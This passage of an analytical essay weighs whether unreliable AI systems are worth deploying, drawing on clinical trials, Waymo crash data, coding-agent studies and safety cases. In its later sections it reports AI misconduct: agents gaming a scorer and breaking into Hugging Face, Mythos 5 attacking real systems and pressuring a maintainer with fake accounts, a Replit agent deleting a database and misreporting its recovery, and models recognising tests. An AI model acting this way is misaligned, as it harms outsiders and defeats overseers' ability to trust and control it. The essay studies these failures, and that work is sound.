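Their results support that prediction only weakly. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 5 to 1 and variance from 5 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. A powerful system could also do great harm even if only a small share of its error is systematic. The models they tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, which takes more coordination than random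 error would produce.

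## When an unreliable system is good enough to use

Doctors misread patients' notes too, so a model's error rate alone doesn't settle whether a hospital should use it to read them. It is more useful to compare the model with doctors on both total expense and the harm caused by mistakes.

### Comparing a system with what it replaces

For each way of doing a job, the average cost of one case is:

cost of the work + cost of checking + (error rate × share of errors nobody catches × cost of an error)

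The best option is the one with the lowest total cost. The cost of an error should include harm to outsiders, whether or not a court would make the company pay for it.

Suppose an importer has to put a customs code on every shipment, and a wrong code costs $1,000 on average in fines and delays. A clerk costs $10 per shipment and gets 3% of the codes wrong. An AI system costs 10 cents per shipment and gets 5% wrong. If the clerk checks the system's codes instead, the checking costs $4 per shipment and catches 80% of the system's mistakes.

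| Option | Work | Checking | Uncaught errors | Total per shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $10.00 | none | 3% × $1,000 = $30 | $40.00 |
| System alone | $0.10 | none | 5% × $1,000 = $50 | $50.10 |
| System, with the clerk checking | $0.10 | $4.00 | 1% × $1,000 = $10 | $14.10 |

The same 95% accurate system is therefore well worth using as an assistant but not alone. If a wrong code cost only $50, using the system alone would be the cheapest option, at $2.60 per shipment, because checking would cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

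The result also depends on the clerk staying alert. A clerk who has seen 19 correct codes in a row may stop looking closely. If the clerk catches only 20% of the mistakes, the assisted option costs $44.10, which is worse than having no system. Predictable errors are easier to catch, because a clerk who knows which kinds of shipment the system tends to get wrong can concentrate on those. This is one reason Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency.

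An average cost is a poor guide when a single mistake could be ruinous. An importer that would go bankrupt after one kind of error should make that error impossible, even if the average cost is low.

### When a person checks the work

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has produced some of the best evidence on AI assistants. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. As they write up a visit, a program called AI Consult sends their notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to read, but the clinician still makes the decision.

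Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The study's figures imply that, without the tool, roughly a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half a treatment error, so even a fallible assistant had many errors to catch.

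But the doctors were judging notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI also funded the study and helped analyse it.

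*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. The study randomised 103 of Penda's clinicians and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

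The trial found no clear benefit to patients, although clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only a fifth of these cases, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound, the clinicians' usual mistake was probably ignoring good advice rather than accepting bad advice.

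The tool is still a reasonable purchase for Penda. It cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. At that price, even a small benefit would justify buying it, provided it causes no serious harm too rare for the trial to detect.

A much larger trial, MASAI, tested AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, and only the riskiest images went to two readers. Radiologists in this group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. In the two years after screening, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer that screening had missed, compared with 1.76 in the other group, so the lighter workload did not appear to cause more missed cancers. The trial can't show whether finding the extra cancers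 saved lives, because some of them might never have made anyone ill.

#### Forecasts that people can score within days

Hurricane forecasting suits AI because forecasters can soon check whether a forecast was right. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools.

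*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model was up to 30% better at predicting a storm's path five days ahead, and about as good at predicting its strength. The human forecasters could consult the model, so they might have done better on storm paths by following it more closely.

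These averages cover only the few storms in part of one season. They are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a storm unlike any in its training data, which is when a forecaster's judgment would be most useful. Keeping forecasters in charge costs little compared with evacuating the wrong stretch of coast.

#### Lawyers who don't check

Many lawyers don't check their legal citations, even though they only have to look up the case and they risk a fine and public embarrassment if they cite an invented one.

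Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin listed 1,398 by early May 2026, and Vaquill, a legal software company, counted 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database had grown by about five cases a day since December.

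Some of the people responsible were professionals whose job is to check what others submit. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order, because both the prosecutor's work and the order contained invented cases. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision for the same reason.

Products made for lawyers reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found specialist research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tools tested are now old, but Charlotin's list for April 2026 still includes lawyers who had used products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

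The count shows that an employer can't assume people will check a machine's work just because checking is easy and they have a strong reason to do it. It can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI. It also leaves out invented cases that no court noticed, and it could rise only because more people use AI or judges look harder.

#### Programmers who misjudged the time saved

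Checking can also use up the time an assistant saves. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

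The study covered experts working on familiar code, for whom AI had the least to add, so it was not good evidence about beginners or unfamiliar projects. The tools have also improved greatly. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect.

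By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. So the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how large.

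The more lasting result is the first study's finding that skilled people misjudged whether a tool was saving them time, even after using it for months. A company that asks its staff whether AI is worth paying for may get an equally unreliable answer.

### When the system acts alone

Letting an AI system act without review saves the time of checking its work, but nobody catches its mistakes, so the harm depends on what the system can access. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Although he had repeatedly told it to make no more changes, it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin got it back by restoring an earlier version.

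Replit's response to the incident is more informative than the incident itself, which can't show how often such agents delete things. Replit's head, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep the database people use for testing separate from the live one. This made a bad command much less damaging, though no less likely. Backups and limits on access are often the easiest way to make an unreliable agent good enough to use, and people can put them in place without understanding the agent.

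Driverless cars can't undo their mistakes, so they need a low error rate. Waymo has published the largest comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had about 182 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the 1,023 or so expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

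Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and its crash records aren't directly comparable with those for human drivers. Waymo has to report nearly every bump, while people don't report about a third of their injury crashes. Waymo raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for this, but the adjustment explains little of the gap. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

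The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than people. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo had 4% more crashes.

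Neither comparison is an experiment. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and the cities in its data have little snow. Its comparison leaves out motorways because it has driven too few miles on them. Its cars can also request help from staff at a remote centre in confusing situations, so the results measure the cars and staff together. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, but a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober driver may gain less.

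The results also don't extend to other companies, because only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a person at the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It covers every company that reports crashes, and its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that its cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at junctions. But this method can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

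Even with these limits, the evidence for Waymo is strong. Its cars sometimes make mistakes that a person wouldn't, but they make so many fewer of the usual ones that replacing human drivers with them on these streets would almost certainly prevent injuries. It is harder to show whether they prevent deaths, because fatal crashes are rare.

### How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose a system has a chance *r* of failing on each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Once this chance has fallen to 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *r*. Solving (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*r* for small *r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials,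 and about 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *r* is 0.0000000109 per mile and 3/*r* is about 275 million. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to drive that many miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this.

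Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that figure, but they don't meet the test, which allows no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that its cars cause only a tenth as many deaths as human drivers do. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Its serious-injury figures are good indirect evidence about deaths, since serious-injury crashes and fatal crashes have similar causes.

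The same calculation shows how little a medical trial can prove by finding no harm. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the AI among 4,693 patients in the AI group. This is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/4,693, or about one patient in 1,560. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so at that rate the tool would seriously harm four or five people a week. Nothing suggests that it does, but the trial can't rule it out. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

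Small audits provide even weaker evidence. Before rolling out the tool widely, Penda scored 99 pieces of advice from an earlier version and found none harmful. The later review of red warnings rated 1.1% of the advice as clearly unsafe. If the earlier version had given unsafe advice at the same rate, Penda would still have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none in a sample of 99.

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use, and that the system stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A language model may behave better when it detects a test. Companies also update their models every few months, and results from an old version count towards the new one only if the new one is at least as safe. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes at least 3,000 test runs without a failure, and may take many more.

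### Drugs that nobody understands

If enough testing can show that a system works, it may not matter that nobody knows how. Medicine is the usual precedent. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, but researchers still disagree about why it helps.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the demand that doctors use only AI systems whose decisions someone can explain. He argues that doctors rightly don't hold their treatments to that standard, because theories about how treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, and careful trials are a better guide. If an opaque system diagnoses a disease more accurately than an interpretable one, requiring doctors to use the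 interpretable one would lead to more wrong diagnoses.

In the 1980s, doctors had a good explanation for why certain heart drugs should save lives, but the drugs were killing patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, as doctors expected, but in a trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of the 755 who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

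London wants regulators to limit each opaque system to the tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate. The comparison with drugs is harder to maintain here. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as it did in 1899, but AI models change. Agweyu and colleagues tested a 2025 version of GPT-4o and warn that their results describe only that moment. A drug also has a short list of approved uses, while people ask a general-purpose model to do thousands of things, most of which nobody has tested.

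Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that an unexplained answer can be worth using but warns about letting such answers accumulate. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he compares finding answers first and explanations later to borrowing money. One such debt may be manageable, but problems arise when unexplained things interact. If nobody knows how 20 drugs work, someone has to test all 190 pairs to find out which are dangerous together. With 40 drugs, there are 780 pairs. A pharmacist who knows how the drugs work can predict many of the dangerous pairs without testing them.

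In one of his examples, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices. One program always set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other always set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they raised the prices by about 27% a round, until a textbook about flies cost more than $23 million. Neither seller would have found the fault by testing only their own program.

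Understanding how a system works is therefore most useful where it can't be tested. Once researchers knew that the pneumonia network was recognising hospitals' metal markers, they could predict that it would do worse at a new hospital without first trying it on patients there. Trials can replace that knowledge when a job is narrow and stable, such as reading mammograms. They can't replace it for an agent with access to a company's email, accounts and code, because nobody could run a trial for every task it might attempt or every other program it might interact with.

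## Whether safety can be understood before systems are built

When trials are not enough, a developer needs other good reasons to expect safe behaviour in untested cases. A developer who understood the system well enough could predict its behaviour in a new situation, explain why it would behave that way, and say what evidence would disprove the explanation. Before training begins there is no system to examine, so the prediction has to come from theory or experience with other models.

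### What a safety case contains

Engineers in dangerous industries set out such reasons in a safety case. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for the model Gemini 2.5. It covers scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people it appears to be helping. Barrett and colleagues examined this case, and in simplified form its parts are:

| Part | What it is | In the Gemini case |
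|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer says is safe, and where | Gemini 2.5 can't cause severe harm by scheming when Google uses it internally |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | An agent under supervision would need the stealth of the best human schemers and a basic awareness of its own situation, and Gemini has neither |
| Evidence | Test results and other facts | Gemini's scores on small tests of both abilities |
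| Defeater | A reason why the claim could be false anyway | An agent might act too fast for its supervisors to stop it, without hiding anything |

People who write a safety case can answer a defeater with better evidence, narrow the claim so that it no longer applies, or accept that the case fails. Several defeaters to the Gemini case remain unanswered. "Basic situational awareness" has no precise definition, so nobody can say which test result would disprove the claim. A model that knew enough about its situation could also recognise the tests and behave differently in them.

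The case rests on Gemini being too weak to scheme successfully. Barrett and colleagues think this kind of argument will probably stop working for the most capable systems. A developer would then have to show either that its controls would hold against a capable schemer or that the model is aligned and wouldn't scheme. Supporters of a halt demand roughly the second kind of proof, covering every setting in which people might use a model. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that makes that argument.

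### Whether decision-makers understand what they approve

An executive can sign a convincing safety case without understanding it, especially if an AI model helped write it. Barrett and colleagues designed their method to prevent this by requiring the decision-maker to understand the safety case, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of a wrong decision, and why this is the right decision to be making.

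For each of these, the decision-maker has to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change in different circumstances, find weaknesses in it and say how to fix them. In one proposed test, they have to defend the case without help from AI. In another, they receive a plausible argument with a logical flaw.

Managers also have to list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If the decision depends on something the manager doesn't understand, the manager must learn it, give good reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

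A team of four spent 12 weeks trying the method on a fictional company that makes robots for shared workplaces. The company wanted a Gemini coding agent to write software for the robots and would accept at most $10 million in losses from faulty code. The Gemini case was little help because reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, and because the case relied on Google's supervision, which customers don't get with the model.

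The team couldn't justify using the agent as the company first proposed. They designed extra checks on its code and ways to limit the damage if bad code got through. They then replaced the original decision with a safer one, which was whether to pay to develop those controls and gather evidence about them.

That was a sensible outcome, and the method deserves some credit for it. But the team had no evidence that the new controls would work, and it set a risk target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it from anything. It also devised tests for the decision-maker but never gave them to anyone, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. The method would be harder to use in a large company, where the chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

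### Theory in advance

If developers could predict which traits training will produce, they could cancel a dangerous training run before it started. The most promising theories treat training as selection, in which approaches that earn reward become more common.

The forum post *Physics of RL* applies this idea to reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even if its developers wouldn't want it to. A habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, but reward-seeking can earn it on every kind. Suppose that on any task, a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use the habit suited to it as to seek reward, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earned reward. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as likely. If the 20 rounds instead cover 20 kinds of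 task, each habit has doubled once and reward-seeking has doubled 20 times, so reward-seeking is about 500 times as likely as the habit on any of those tasks.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues made this approach more exact in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework, which they checked against several training set-ups, measures how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

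This is progress on a subject that people had mostly argued about without measurements, but it doesn't yet let developers predict a model's character before training it. Researchers have to think of a trait before they can measure what favours it, and using measurements from one training run to predict a much larger one assumes that the same pressures will apply.

Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during training. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

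### Experiments on weaker models

Researchers can also train small systems, see what goals they learn, and hope that larger systems learn in the same way. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a much larger scale than the CoinRun experiment, training agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and then observing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Conspicuous features of the environments strongly influenced which goals the agents carried over.

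It's much less clear when such findings carry over to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. But nobody yet knows which differences between two models matter, and a developer would need to know that to use a smaller model as a guide to a larger one.

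Deleting the training data linked to a bad trait can fail to remove the trait. Developers often train a model on example answers written by another model, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini that got confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data pass the traits on.

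Good traits may spread in the same way. OpenAI trained a model on a small number of realistic conversations designed to encourage honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, and reported that the benefits carried over to other settings. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the traits would persist when a difficult task gives the model a reason to drop them.

### Looking inside models

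If researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings, good behaviour in a test would matter much less. They would still have to train the model, but they could check its goals during training and before anyone used it.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, argued in October 2026 that those insides may be easier to understand than most researchers think. Researchers had generally assumed that a single unit in a network often handles several unrelated ideas. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises Cammarata's evidence from one open model, in which about 90% of units seemed to have one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa calls the conclusion a working hypothesis and its most optimistic version highly speculative.

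Even if Cammarata is right, researchers who know what each unit does would still have to work out how the units combine to make a model pursue one aim rather than another, and no laboratory can yet do this reliably.

### Behavioural tests and models that recognise them

Laboratories increasingly test an AI model before release by having another model audit it in many invented situations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) planted hidden behaviours in models and rewarded an auditor for investigating them well. Under their first two scoring methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. When trained with a better method, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model without the auditing training.

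Auditing has improved, but the situations invented for audits are often unrealistic. Rosu and Wang cite a study in which the auditing systems that laboratories use mostly failed against models trained to resist them. Even a perfect auditor would need thousands of runs without a failure to rule out a rare one.

A more basic problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety. In a related finding, Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, without prompting, how its answers might be used to train future models. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that its developer would approve of. A model with other goals could reason the same way and behave well until its training was over.

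### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In 2026 three groups investigated serious failures by highly capable models. All the failures happened during tests of hacking ability with the usual safeguards off, so they are weak evidence about how often models misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence about how well developers could predict and explain their models' behaviour.

OpenAI ran its agents in separate test environments that should have isolated them, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation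 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators, who had only six days at OpenAI, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. That fits the theory of reward-seeking better, though one incident can't confirm it. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fakes, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to understand agents by reading their records.

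After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. It announced in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic thought at first that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated.

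By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its explanation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

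They also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't been working on the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls this biased reasoning.

Looking inside the model added little, as it only "weakly suggested" that some of what Mythos 5 wrote didn't match its internal state. Anthropic has one of the strongest teams in this field and knew which moments to examine, so the result is a fair indication of how much the method still has to improve. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the surroundings were simulated. Other monitors would have caught the incident.

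Anthropic admits that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

**The UK's replays.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Cyber Daily reports that AISI hadn't told the model not to deceive outsiders, because it wasn't clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner to accept it. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted.

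In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the stranger was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and against the rules, but after 16 edits it still attacked every time. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

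A developer who asked Mythos 5 only about right and wrong would have got reassuring answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to be sure.

They then put eight models through 100 invented scenarios:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
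|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 refrained from the attack mostly because it predicted that the attack would be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it.

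Anthropic's newer models may have scored low because they are better behaved or because they are better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its software tools were returning fabricated results.

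In Anthropic's own replication, which used a different simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the exercise was a simulation. Mythos 5 did worst of Anthropic's models in both sets of tests, but a developer estimating how often Opus 5 would do this in the real world could get 1% or 30%, depending on the test.

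### Two readings of the same failures

Supporters of building in stages can argue that only building the systems revealed these failures. AISI and Anthropic both employ experts in this subject, and neither expected what Mythos 5 did. The replays needed a model that could attempt the attack, which is Amodei's point that researchers need capable systems to study. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation.

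Supporters of waiting can argue that the same failures show developers built systems before understanding them. Researchers had foreseen the general problem. Ajeya Cotra warned in 2022 that training could produce models that pursue whatever earns them reward. In 2026 she was one of the investigators at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's copy of the *Brief independent investigation* (2026). Anthropic had also seen milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. It trained stronger models without knowing the cause, and its September review found no single root cause.

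The first reading is right about the details. AISI could not have predicted from any theory available in 2025 that Mythos 5 would condemn an attack when asked about it but carry it out when working. Small models might have shown the same inconsistency, but nobody could have known that it would appear in a large one, or how often.

The timing of events better supports the second reading. Learning from each system works only if the developer notices its failures before building the next. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, after later models had broken into other organisations' systems. AISI's explanation of Mythos 5 came out in October, when Anthropic already had newer models that were harder to test because they recognised tests more often.

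Some of the harm could also have been prevented without understanding the models. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is a reason to fix the environments first, but OpenAI's agents were also meant to be isolated, and isolation gets harder to guarantee as models become better at finding flaws in it.

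To show how much it has learned, a laboratory could publish a forecast before training its next model, stating which of these behaviours it expects, in what circumstances and how often. Outsiders could then check the forecast against the trained model. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be an especially important test of a decision-maker's understanding. The accuracy of a series of forecasts would be good evidence of whether developers can yet understand a system before they build it.

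## Whether waiting would reduce the danger

Developers who can't yet forecast how a new model will behave could wait until they can. Waiting makes people safer only if somebody learns something useful in the meantime, and it may achieve nothing if a rival keeps building.

### When waiting is worth what it costs

Suppose a farming region can release a beetle that eats a crop pest. If the beetle eats only the pest, releasing it is worth $20 million. There is a 10% chance that it also eats the crops, in which case the region loses $30 million because nobody can recapture the beetles. Releasing them now is worth $15 million on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30). A one-year greenhouse trial would show whether the beetle eats the crops, but the delay would take $1 million off the value of a successful release. Waiting for the trial is worth $17.1 million on average (0.9 × 19).

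The region should wait, even though releasing the beetles now would probably do more good than harm. It would have no reason to wait if it learned nothing from the trial, or if people could cheaply recapture the beetles.

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw that appears at a random time, and some sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. The more capable the technology is, the more damage the flaw does.

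In their main example, there is a 20% chance of a flaw, which would take 20 years on average to appear and would trap half of the sectors using the technology. Each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely, and by their formula its probability falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40.

If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, then under the formula no sector should switch for about 18 years, and the last should switch after about 40. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster growth increases both the benefits and the damage in any sector that gets stuck with the new technology, so the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

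This result depends on some sectors being unable to switch back after a disaster. If every sector could, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the flaw equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against this assumption, because AISI and Anthropic learned how Mythos 5 behaves by running it. If learning requires use, a few limited trials could be better than waiting.

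Because the new technology in this model also keeps improving while nobody uses it, the model supports slow deployment rather than a halt to building. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has a rival model in which making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. This approach is weakest for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay.

### Deaths during a delay

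Acemoglu and Lensman measure the harm of waiting in lost output, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in lost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today would live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, they would live about another 1,400, because everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching gives a longer average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below 97%.

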